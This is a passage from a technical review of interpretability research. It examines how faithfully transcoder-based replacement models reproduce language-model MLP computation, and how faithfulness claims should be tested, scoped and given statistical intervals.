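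Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer. For each real neuron, they found the learned feature with the closest direction and took the cosine similarity, then averaged over all neurons. They compared write directions for both models and read directions for the transcoder only. The table gives averages over three training runs. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka training requires smaller subsets of the features to give good reconstructions on their own.

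| Sparsity method | Normalized error: transcoder | Normalized error: SAE | Write similarity: transcoder | Write similarity: SAE | Read similarity: transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.493 |
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.564 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.593 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.564 |
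| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.422 |

The transcoder does better than the SAE on every measure in every row. This is surprising because the SAE has the easier task and its architecture could also represent the correct output directions. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that imitating a computation constrains the features more than reconstructing its result.

But the transcoder's absolute scores matter more than its lead for judging whether it uses the same mechanism. With 8 active features, it leaves only about 1% of the output unexplained, yet its average cosine similarity to the neurons is 0.709 for the directions they write and 0.564 for those they read. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.564 to its target captures only about a third of the target's squared length. Some similarity would arise by chance, since the closest of 8,192 random directions in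 a 256-dimensional space has a cosine of about 0.24 to a given target. So the transcoder has learned a good deal about the neurons, but it gets nearly all of the output right without recovering most of them precisely, even though it could have copied them exactly.

The gap may look larger than it is in practice. The average counts every neuron equally, including those that are almost never active and hardly affect the error. A feature's reading direction can also differ from the neuron's without any effect if the MLP's inputs never vary along the difference. Weighting each neuron by how much it contributes to the output would show how much of the gap these explanations account for.

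The similarity scores are too generous in one respect, because they match the reading and writing directions separately. One feature can match what a neuron reads while a different feature matches what it writes, so a transcoder could score well on both without containing any single feature that does what the neuron does. Requiring the same feature to match both directions would better test whether the transcoder uses the same mechanism.

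Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a transcoder can't use convenient but unfaithful features, because it has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour on all kinds of input. Olah's memorizing feature is a counterexample when some inputs repeat, and children's stories often repeat phrases such as "Once upon a time". Researchers could use the released models to check whether any transcoder features are specific to such phrases when no neuron is.

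The transcoder's advantage may also not carry over to ordinary models. In the earlier single-layer tests on Pythia-160M, a plain transcoder raised the loss more than an SAE did. Those tests measured predictions, not the recovery of neurons, but they used an MLP that doesn't already look like a transcoder. The sparse-transformer experiment covers one layer of one small model and doesn't include CLTs.

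A second experiment in the same work could make the test more realistic. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. The dense MLP left about 8% of the output unexplained, and each of its neurons combined roughly 150 of the sparse neurons, much as superposition would predict. Training a transcoder on the dense MLP would show whether the transcoder recovers the sparse neurons. They would be an imperfect reference, since the dense MLP only approximates the sparse one, but the set-up would be closer to what transcoders face in a real language model.

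## What do interventions show about transcoders in real models?

When researchers make the same change inside a language model and inside its local replacement model, the two respond similarly one layer later, but their responses increasingly differ over later layers. Comparing such responses is the main way to test mechanistic faithfulness in real models, whose steps nobody knows in advance. The results so far support some specific claims about how a model works, but not the claim that a whole replacement model computes in the same way as the original.

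### Making the same change in both models

Ameisen and colleagues ran this comparison on their 18-layer research model. It works as follows.

1. Run both models on a prompt and record their activations, which are identical.
2. Make the same perturbation in both at one token position.
3. Let both models finish. The original recomputes its MLPs. The replacement recomputes its features, which can switch on or off, but keeps its stored error terms. Both keep the attention patterns from the first run.
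4. At each later layer, subtract the first run's activations from the new ones. The difference is that model's response.

Cosine similarity measures whether the two responses point in the same direction, and the normalized error is the squared difference between them divided by the squared size of the original's response.

The stored error terms guarantee the match in the first step, so only the responses can test the transcoder. Write $M$ for an MLP, $T$ for its transcoder and $x$ for the input on the unperturbed prompt. With the stored error term, the replacement's output for a changed input $x + \delta$ is $T(x+\delta) + M(x) - T(x)$. The changes in output are therefore

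$$M(x+\delta) - M(x) \quad \text{in the original}, \qquad T(x+\delta) - T(x) \quad \text{in the replacement}.$$

The table compares these changes for the two-coordinate MLP from the first section when its input moves from $(2, 1)$ to $(3, 1)$. The change in the residual stream includes the perturbation itself, which bypasses the MLP.

| Model | Change in MLP output | Change in the stream | Cosine similarity | Normalized error |
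|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | – | – |
| Transcoder with one active feature | (0.8, −0.1) | (1.8, −0.1) | 0.998 | 0.04 |
| Transcoder that always returns zero | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.11 |

The transcoder that has learned nothing gets a perfect cosine similarity because both models carry forward a perturbation that already points in the right direction. Its error is larger, though, so both the direction and the size matter.

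Ameisen and colleagues tried three kinds of perturbation. They added the direction that a feature reads, added a random direction, or changed a feature in an earlier layer. They consider the last kind closest to what happens in ordinary use. A random direction may hardly affect the model, while the replacement is most sensitive to the directions that features read.

One layer after the perturbation, the reported cosine similarity is about 0.8 and the reported normalized error is about 0.4. The appendix gives cosine similarities of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) across settings. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized error of 0.4, so the averages are consistent with responses that are about the right size but point in a somewhat wrong direction.

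A score of 0.8 is hard to judge without a baseline. If the comparison uses the residual stream, a replacement whose transcoders never respond would also score above zero, as in the table. Running the test with such a replacement would show how much of the agreement the transcoders produce.

### Drift over later layers

The discrepancies get much larger with each layer. The direction of the response becomes gradually less accurate, but its size can be far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect frozen normalization is the cause. When a perturbation lengthens the stream vector, the original model divides by a larger number before the next sublayer, which dampens the effect. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number. If this exaggerated the response by 20% at each layer, the response would be about six times too large after ten layers.

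CLTs with larger dictionaries did not respond more faithfully to interventions. CLTs of all sizes matched the direction of the effects about equally well, with signs of a slight decline in the largest, but larger CLTs made worse errors in magnitude. Yet larger CLTs matched the original model's next token more often, and error terms made up less of their attribution graphs. A researcher who chose a CLT by those two scores could get one that responds less faithfully to interventions.

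Per-layer transcoders and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. The per-layer version had a lower normalized error after one layer, but in the largest dictionaries its errors accumulated slightly faster after several layers. These averages over many perturbations are a poor test of whether CLTs skip steps, because a few skipped steps in a large model would hardly change them. In the Boolean network, the shortcut showed only when a researcher changed the intermediate result that the CLT had bypassed.

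### Do graphs predict what an ablation will do?

Another test uses the replacement model only to produce a graph, then checks the graph's predictions in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts by removing each feature's contribution from the original model's MLP outputs, and recorded how downstream features changed.

Ablating a cross-layer feature can count its effect twice because the feature writes to many layers. Suppose it writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the layer 3 output partly depends on the layer 2 output. Removing the feature's contribution at layer 2 already changes layer 3, so removing it again at layer 3 counts the effect twice. A procedure called constrained patching avoids this by computing the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers once, holding them fixed, and letting only the layers after that range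 respond. In this test, the range began at the feature's own layer and ended two layers later.

They compared the relative change in each downstream feature's activation with the ablated feature's influence on it in the graph, summed over all paths. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.72. In the three examples they plot, few pairs had large influence and no effect, or little influence and a large effect. They also measured how much each ablation changed the next-token probabilities. A feature's total influence on the output predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

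The graphs therefore help to identify which features matter. But the correlation can't show whether one feature raises or lowers another, because influence is unsigned and the researchers took the absolute value of the effects. A graph in which A raises B would score just as well if A actually lowered B by the same amount. Rankings also ignore the size of an effect, as the earlier comparison of correlation with average error showed.

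The test is also easier to pass than it looks, because the procedure nearly guarantees some of the agreement. Suppose that in a graph, feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of a token. With attention patterns fixed, the effect of A on B is a product of fixed weights, so ablating A will lower B almost regardless of how the original model works. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and say that the real test is whether C and the token also change as predicted. The 0.72 correlation includes pairs with and without a direct edge, and reporting it separately for pairs without one would be more informative.

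Dividing by a feature's original activation also leaves out initially inactive features, some of which can matter a great deal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found "can't answer" features that stay off when features for a familiar person or fact suppress them. Ablating the suppressing features can turn them on, but this can't be predicted from a standard attribution graph, which shows only active features.

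### Testing one claim at a time

Ameisen and colleagues use attribution graphs to generate hypotheses about specific mechanisms, then test each hypothesis in the original model. They don't claim that the replacement model is faithful as a whole.

In their study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", the graph has one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. The researchers set the features for the final 6 of 36 to the negative of their original values. The features in the last-digit pathway weakened, those for the approximate size mostly did not, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9+9. But when they did the same to the features for the final 9 of 59, the model answered 91. The last digit of 6+6 would have made it 92. The experiments support the division into pathways, but the graph doesn't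 account for the exact answers.

Intervention experiments leave the researcher a lot of freedom. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a group of similar features together, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. They often need to push features well past zero. In the acronym example, setting a feature for "say something with A in second place" to the negative of its original value had only a minor effect on the output, while five times that strength had a clear effect. A reasonable explanation is that the group contained only this feature, and several others do similar work. But a hypothesis is more likely to pass if the researcher can keep adjusting the test until it shows an effect. Very strong interventions may also put the model in states it never reaches on its own. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), who use interventions to test several other interpretability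 methods in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, note that edited activations aren't necessarily ones the model would normally produce.

Treating graphs as hypotheses is a good answer to the objection that the replacement model is unfaithful, as long as the claim is specific and positive. If ablating the features for "Michael Jordan" makes the original model less likely to answer "basketball", that is a fact about the original model, regardless of what led researchers to try it. A poor replacement model would mostly waste their time by suggesting hypotheses that fail.

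Interventions chosen from the graph can't test steps that are missing from it. Someone using only the CLT graph for the MIT licence, for example, would never have thought to test the verb-list features. Success in selected case studies also doesn't show how often a randomly chosen edge would pass an intervention test. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" and say that a researcher should ideally be able to predict how perturbing any feature at any layer affects any other. They find that predictions of these effects are reasonably good a few layers after a perturbation but much worse many layers after it.

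### Features that match single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that correspond to something in the original model's weights, rather than perturbing a replacement model. They define a neuron feature as one whose reading and writing directions both closely match those of the same MLP neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the test.

In the gated MLPs studied, a neuron has two reading directions. Its activation is $a = \sigma(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the identity for large positive ones. Strong positive activations respond mainly to the direction $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ and strong negative ones to $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$, and a feature can match either direction.

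Neuron features are a minority in most transcoders, but they are active much more often than other features. In one public transcoder two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they make up 8.9% of the features and 63.8% of the activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the shares are 37.1% and 82.8%. Neuron features are less common in the first half of most of the models.

To see which features reproduce the MLP's computation, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians, the matrices of local derivatives that Olah's training penalty also uses. If feature $f$ reads the direction $e_f$ and writes the direction $d_f$, the transcoder's Jacobian on an input is the sum over active features

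$$J_{\text{transcoder}} = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top}.$$

The transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over features, so it can be computed separately for neuron features and for all other features. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity to the MLP's Jacobian, with each matrix flattened into a vector, was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the remaining features. Results were similar at other late layers and for transcoders of the 12B and 27B models.

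A score of 0.3 is less damning than it sounds, because having only 47 active features limits the transcoder's Jacobian to a rank of 47. The best possible score for a matrix of rank $k$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the MLP's Jacobian, from largest to smallest. If 1,000 singular values were equal, even a perfect choice of 47 directions would score only 0.22. But rank isn't the whole explanation here. Keeping only the MLP's own most active neurons, as many as the transcoder had active features, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders in late layers, and came most of the way to the best possible score.

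The 0.3 also doesn't contradict the cosine similarity of 0.8 from the perturbation test. The two figures come from different models and transcoders. The Jacobian comparison covers only the MLP, excluding what the residual stream carries past it, and weights all input directions equally, including those that ordinary text hardly uses.

In a preliminary look at two public CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles a neuron in its own layer, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but features that correctly merge similar neurons from several layers could produce the same correlation.

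### Do two training runs find the same features?

If a feature reflects something in the original model, we might expect a second training run to find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run contained a feature whose reading and writing directions each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own. Counts are in thousands.

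| Total features | Recurring | Neuron features | Both | Share of recurring features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 78% |
| 128 | 16.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 67% |
| 256 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 22.0 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 48% |

Making the transcoder about 32 times as wide only a little more than doubles the number of recurring features, so their share of all features falls from about 30% to 2%. Around 90% or more of the neuron features in each row recur, but most of the other features don't.

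Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP, but their own results for JumpReLU transcoders don't support such a general claim. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 features recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 80% of the recurring features matched no single neuron. They acknowledge this group but don't explain it. The public Gemma transcoders in the Jacobian test also use JumpReLU, so the evidence that non-neuron features miss the MLP's local behaviour comes from a different kind of transcoder than most of the evidence that they are unstable.

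Training may explain part of the instability. In a TopK transcoder, the reading directions of features that don't match a neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random starting values. Features that barely move during training will differ between runs that start from different random values. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most of the features that were ever active had moved far from their starting values.

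Recurrence across training runs doesn't prove faithfulness either. If the training loss rewards a shortcut, as it did for the CLT on the Boolean network, many runs may learn it. Two transcoders with different features might respond the same way to every intervention, for example if one splits a concept into three features and the other into four. Applying the same perturbations to both would show whether the differences affect their responses or only the feature labels.

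### Removing the features for addition

The most direct intervention in Shabalin and Piotrowski's paper is on addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues had traced this ability to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write to a small subspace of the MLP's output. In a public transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features whose writing directions have at least 40% of their length inside the same subspace. Of these features, 63 have a writing direction that closely matches that of one of the neurons, and the other 24 match less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski subtracted the features' contributions from the original model's MLP output and measured the model's accuracy on addition problems.

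| What they removed | Accuracy on addition (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3 |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6 |
| All 87 features | 30.6 |
| The 63 closely matching features | 75.2 |
| The 63 closely matching features, at double strength | 43.7 |

Removing the other 24 features alone had no noticeable effect, even at up to four times their normal strength. The paper's main text presents the drop to 30.6% as the effect of removing the neuron features, but according to the appendix, that drop requires removing all 87 features. Removing the 63 closely matching features alone causes a drop of 19 percentage points, and removing the other 24 as well adds another 45.

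Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 features artefacts of incomplete training. That is hard to reconcile with the combined result, especially since only 10 of them are active on the addition problems. The model may have enough margin to lose either part of the signal and still put the right answer first most of the time, but not enough to lose both. In that case, the 24 features carry part of the original's computation, even if no single neuron corresponds to them.

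The experiment shows that the transcoder's features capture most of what this layer contributes to addition. It doesn't test whether a replacement model would add in the same way, because the researchers removed the features from the original model and then ran that model's own later layers. Subtracting random vectors of the same size within the same subspace would help show how much the choice of features matters.

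### What a local derivative can miss

A Jacobian describes the response to a very small change, but ablating or reversing a feature is a large change. Suppose an MLP neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$, the current input is $x = 0.5$, and the transcoder has no feature for this neuron. The MLP and the transcoder both output 0 and continue to do so if $x$ moves slightly, so their Jacobians agree. If an intervention raises $x$ to 3, the MLP returns 2 and the transcoder still returns 0.

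JumpReLU features add another gap. A feature with a threshold of 1 outputs 0 at an input of 0.99 and 1.01 at an input of 1.01. Its derivative is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so the Jacobian does not capture the jump. An intervention that moves many features across their thresholds can therefore have effects that no comparison of local derivatives would predict.

The main results of Shabalin and Piotrowski rest on such first-order tests. They cover per-layer transcoders for dense base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, tested on mostly English text. The results could differ for chat models or for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP neurons.

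### Causes hidden by frozen attention

The perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed in both the original model and the replacement model. This allows a fair comparison of the MLPs with the transcoders, but it excludes any effect a perturbation would have by changing where the model attends. The two models can therefore respond similarly to a perturbation in these tests even if it would have a quite different effect in ordinary use.

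Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Small transformers handle such text with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. An induction head attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The attribution graph for Haiku shows that information about "Sally" reached the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to that token.

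Suppose a researcher weakens the model's representation of the first "Aunt". If Haiku uses an induction head here, the head would probably attend less to "Sally", and the prediction could change. With frozen attention patterns, the head keeps copying "Sally" in both models, so they would agree almost perfectly and the test would wrongly suggest that the first "Aunt" doesn't affect the prediction.

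The same problem can hide the main step of a computation. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, its graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B earlier in the prompt and to features on the tokens after it. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers later found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. They suspect that the features direct attention to the right option, but call this explanation conjecture.

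Running each perturbation twice in the original model, once with frozen attention and once with live attention, would show how much of its effect depends on attention. The frozen comparison covers most of the effect on that prompt if the two results are close. If they differ widely, the main cause remains unexplained even when the frozen models agree perfectly.

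## What should a faithfulness claim state, and on how much evidence?

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a description of the test that produced it, because changing the prompts, the replaced layers or the interventions can turn a high score into a low one. The number of prompts also matters, because fifty independent prompts determine a match rate only to within about 19 percentage points. Even a very large test doesn't establish how the replacement model behaves on kinds of text that the researchers never sampled.

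### What a claim should specify

Three papers cover part of what a faithfulness claim should state. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to define the model, layers and behaviours they study, compare with baselines, repeat the analysis with different seeds and settings, estimate uncertainty and report failures. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a statistical method for intervention tests and asks researchers to state the inputs, interventions and score. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, sets out controls for claims about what a model uses internally, including a check on the actual size of each intervention.

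The table combines these requests with items labelled "inferred", which none of the three papers lists. The inferred items come from the experiments in earlier sections, where changing them changed the result or its meaning. The examples all describe the same hypothetical test.

| What to state | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and version | Gemma 3 4B, chat version | Barez and colleagues |
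| Replaced parts | All 34 MLPs, at every token position | Barez and colleagues for layers; positions inferred |
| What is live, frozen or corrected | Live attention and normalization, no error terms | Inferred |
| Transcoder | Per-layer, 262,000 features, average L0 of 50, trained on conversations | Inferred |
| Training runs | Three random seeds, with a score for each | Barez and colleagues |
| Inputs and filters | 2,100 user requests drawn at random, none excluded | Asiaee for inputs; filters inferred |
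| Scored positions | Every token of the response | Inferred |
| Source of the text | The original model, at temperature 1, up to 500 tokens | Inferred |
| Measure | Top-1 agreement, averaged within each response | Asiaee |
| Baselines | Each MLP's average output; its most active neurons | Barez and colleagues |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval that treats each response as one observation | Asiaee; Barez and colleagues |
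| Interventions | Ablation of one active feature, with the size of the resulting change | Asiaee; Eftekharizadeh for size |
| Failures and gaps | The worst responses; no tests on code | Barez and colleagues for failures; gaps inferred |

Most of this information fits in a caption. One table in *DifFRACT* states that transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs at every step, on 512 prompts at a resolution of 512 × 512, and that each model's latent error is measured in its own latent space. Its main weakness is that it uses the term "full replacement model" for networks that keep many of their original MLPs.

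Documentation for public transcoders can be incomplete. McDougall and colleagues' web page for their transcoders for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B gives the model version, layers, widths and target ranges for L0, but no fidelity scores or description of evaluation text. One of its examples also lists the wrong original model, a base model with 270 million parameters, so anyone who copied that line would misidentify the model.

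### The 50% result as a scoped claim

In their introduction, Ameisen and colleagues say that the replacement model matches the original's outputs in about 50% of cases. With the details from the rest of their paper, the claim becomes:

> The original model is an 18-layer research model trained only to predict text. One cross-layer transcoder replaces all 17 of its MLP layers. The transcoder has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and was trained on about 3 billion tokens. The replacement model computes attention and normalization itself and includes no error terms. The test prompts are short passages from the Pile, excluding its books. Each ends where the original's most likely next token is correct and has a probability below 80%. The replacement's most likely next token matches the original's on 50% of these prompts.

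The paper reports 260 prompts for its attribution-graph evaluation but doesn't report the number used for this test, an interval for the 50%, or how much the rate varies between training runs. The test covers one token after an existing passage, so it doesn't show how the replacement generates text, responds to interventions or performs on conversations.

An abstract has no room for all this, but it can state the most important conditions in one sentence: "With every MLP replaced, the model kept its most likely next token on half of the test prompts where its prediction was correct but less than 80% confident." Readers could mistake "50% of cases" for a rate on ordinary text.

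A paper can also describe its own result too broadly. Mao and colleagues define top-1 agreement as the share of prompts on which the two models predict the same next token at one position. They then write that their smallest replacement model matches the original on 98.7% "of tokens". That wording suggests they tested every token of a text, which they did not do.

### Assumptions behind a causal claim

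A match rate describes outputs. Researchers often want to make a stronger claim, such as that a group of features causes an answer, but that claim depends on assumptions that the match rate doesn't test. Lin and Liu argue in *Position* (May 2026) that researchers should state these assumptions, which they call identification assumptions. In causal inference, the term refers to the conditions under which data support a causal conclusion.

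Suppose a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another, and the output changes as predicted. This isn't enough to show that the model normally uses that activation to produce the output, because the copied activation may have worked through a pathway that is usually inactive. Makelov and colleagues have shown that this can happen.

Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers, including the 2024 transcoder paper by Dunefsky and colleagues. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a validation metric, such as faithfulness or an ablation effect, as causal support without stating the assumptions that would justify doing so, and three more did this in part. The transcoder paper was among the five, and Lin and Liu found that it discussed some assumptions but included no test that could have refuted its causal claims.

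Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person classified them, so the counts don't estimate how common the practice is. For a second audit, two readers classified 30 papers. None was recorded as having a dedicated section. The number that substituted a validation metric for assumptions is 19 if every disagreement is resolved in favor of the reader who saw less substitution, and 26 under a more permissive rule. The readers agreed on whether a paper made this substitution in 77% of cases, and on whether it disclosed its assumptions in 57%. Lin and Liu accept that the exact counts depend on the coding rule.

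The finding that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions is weaker than it sounds, because the readers saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. An abstract can't contain such a section. Only the audit of ten papers looked for one in the main text.

The recommendations don't depend on the counts. Lin and Liu ask researchers to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
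2. Name the strategy that links the evidence to the cause.
3. List the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test or a sensitivity analysis, or describe a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

In the MIT licence example, we can conclude from the cross-layer graph that Gemma 2 2B recites "sell" without using grammar only if the transcoder didn't skip a step. The grammar features in the per-layer graph suggest that it may have. If it did, the cross-layer graph can still suggest which features promote "sell", but it can't show that grammar plays no part.

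One objection is that such sections could become boilerplate. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should distinguish substantive assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. A researcher who makes no causal claim doesn't need the section and can report the 50% match rate without it.

### Controls for a positive result

Even a well-described intervention can have an effect for the wrong reason. Eftekharizadeh tested whether language models use a misleading hint when they explain their answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The hint raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points.

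In the strongest case, a direction in a model's activations predicted the hinted option with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Intervening on this direction had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry. By that comparison, the model seemed to use the hint in its explanation. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction the same way but with shuffled hint labels. Intervening on it produced 61% to 76% of the original effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on which option the hint named.

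The same control would suit many transcoder experiments. Suppose a researcher searches 100,000 features for the one that best separates prompts with verb lists from prompts without them, then shows that steering with it changes the grammar of the output. A random feature is a weak baseline because the search favours features that are active on these prompts. Repeating the search with shuffled labels and steering with the feature it selects would show how much of the effect comes from the search.

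Interventions also need to be comparable in size. Eftekharizadeh found that directions of equal length could still change activations by different amounts. When Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders, they scaled each perturbation at layer 5 so that it changed layer 6 by a constant proportion, because their normalized error depends on the size of the perturbation.

Eftekharizadeh chose the methods and intervention sites on some questions and then analysed a separate set once, to avoid adjusting the test until it succeeded. Researchers who choose the layer range or steering strength with the largest effect could also measure that effect once on separate prompts, because the effect measured on the prompts used for the choice will tend to be too large.

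If a result fails its control, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the claim is "not established" for that intervention, site, measure and strength. This caution is sensible because, in the addition experiment in Llama 3.1 8B, the 24 features that seemed not to matter when removed alone did matter once the other 63 were gone.

### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a researcher draws $n$ prompts independently from a stated collection and gives each a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average is likely to be from the average over the whole collection. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference is no more than

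$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(2/\delta)$ is about 3.69. With 50 prompts, $\varepsilon = \sqrt{3.69/100} \approx 0.19$, so an observed match rate of 70% is compatible with true rates from 51% to 89%.

| Independent prompts | Half-width at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 150 | 0.11 |
| 260 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.06 |
| 2,050 | 0.03 |

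Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many prompts. If the 50% match rate came from 260 prompts, it would be compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 58%.

Hoeffding's inequality works for any bounded score, but it gives needlessly wide intervals when nearly all scores are the same. For yes-or-no scores, an exact binomial interval is usually narrower. Mao and colleagues found 148 matches in 150 prompts for their two models with sparser transcoders and 146 for the other two. If the prompts are independent, the exact intervals are 95.3% to 99.8% and 93.3% to 99.3%. These overlap so much that the results give little support to their remark that the sparser transcoders might be slightly more faithful.

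They report intervals for their interventions but not for this agreement test. In the smallest model, for example, ablating the features most important for managing memories changed the target token's probability by 0.259 more (95% interval 0.198 to 0.321) than ablating random features from the same layers.

A replacement model can pass every prompt in a test and still fail on others. If it fails on 1% of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent prompts is $0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$. Zero failures in 300 prompts therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%, which could still mean about 100 failures in 10,000 prompts. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

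These intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the random seed. A thousand more prompts would give a better estimate for the same transcoder, but they wouldn't show what another training run would produce. If three runs give match rates of 44%, 50% and 56%, any one of them is a poor guide to the training method, however narrow its interval. One run is enough for a claim about one released transcoder, but a claim that one design is better than another needs several runs of each.

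### Why a thousand tokens are not a thousand observations

Tokens in the same text are not independent samples, because they share a topic, a language and a format, and a badly reconstructed early token can affect every later position through attention. If a researcher tested 50 texts of 1,000 tokens each and treated them as 50,000 independent samples, the half-width would be 0.006, which is far too small. The half-width for 50 prompts is 0.19.

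A standard approximation shows how much this matters. If each of $N$ texts contributes $m$ tokens, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two tokens from the same text, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

The 50,000 tokens are equivalent to about 980 independent ones if $\rho$ is 0.05, and to only 50 if $\rho$ is 1. In practice $\rho$ varies, so researchers have to estimate it or use a method that doesn't require it.

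The simplest solution is to average the scores within each text and treat each average as one observation. This gives short and long texts equal weight. Researchers who want to keep an average over tokens can instead use a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole texts at random many times to measure how much the average varies.

Separate prompts can also be related. Mao and colleagues built prompts from conversation sessions, one for each fact the model had to add to its memory, so several prompts can come from the same session. Other prompts share a template, and 500 versions of a sentence with different names are still weak evidence about other sentences. The session or template is therefore a better unit to count than the prompt.

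### Averaging over stated interventions

An intervention test samples two things, an input and a change to make inside the model. Certified Interventional Fidelity, which Asiaee introduced in July, therefore defines the result as an average over both:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\, I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. The result is "certified" at 0.90 if the whole confidence interval lies above 0.90.

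The definition is easy to apply to transcoders, although Asiaee did not test the method on them. $X$ could be a random passage from a stated collection, and $I$ could be the ablation of one active feature. The score $Y$ could be 1 if the original and replacement models have the same most likely token after the ablation, and 0 otherwise.

The choice of $\Pi$ can decide the result. Suppose a local replacement model starts with the same prediction as the original, and only 5% of ablations change the original's top token. The replacement then scores 95% even if ablations never change its prediction, and with enough prompts a researcher could certify it as at least 90% faithful. Reporting how often the original's prediction changes, and scoring those cases separately, would expose the problem.

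Asiaee's first experiment shows how much the strength of an intervention can matter. The original model was a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and the substitutes kept 256 of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. For each test, Asiaee took two images and replaced some of the unit values from the first with those from the second. Fidelity is the share of tests in which the original and the substitute then gave the same digit.

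| How the substitute was made | Fidelity when swapping 10% of units | Fidelity when swapping 50% of units |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Replacing units with learned linear combinations | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Removing random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

The percentages are averages because each unit had a 10% or 50% chance of being swapped. The best substitute is almost perfect under mild interventions but wrong in nearly a third of tests under strong ones, so reporting "99% faithful" without the swap rate would be misleading.

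The choice of measure also affected the fidelity score, but only under strong interventions. At swap rates up to 20%, the intervals for three measures overlapped. At 50%, fidelity was 0.674 when based on matching digits and 0.578 when based on KL divergence, and their intervals did not overlap.

### Checking results during a test

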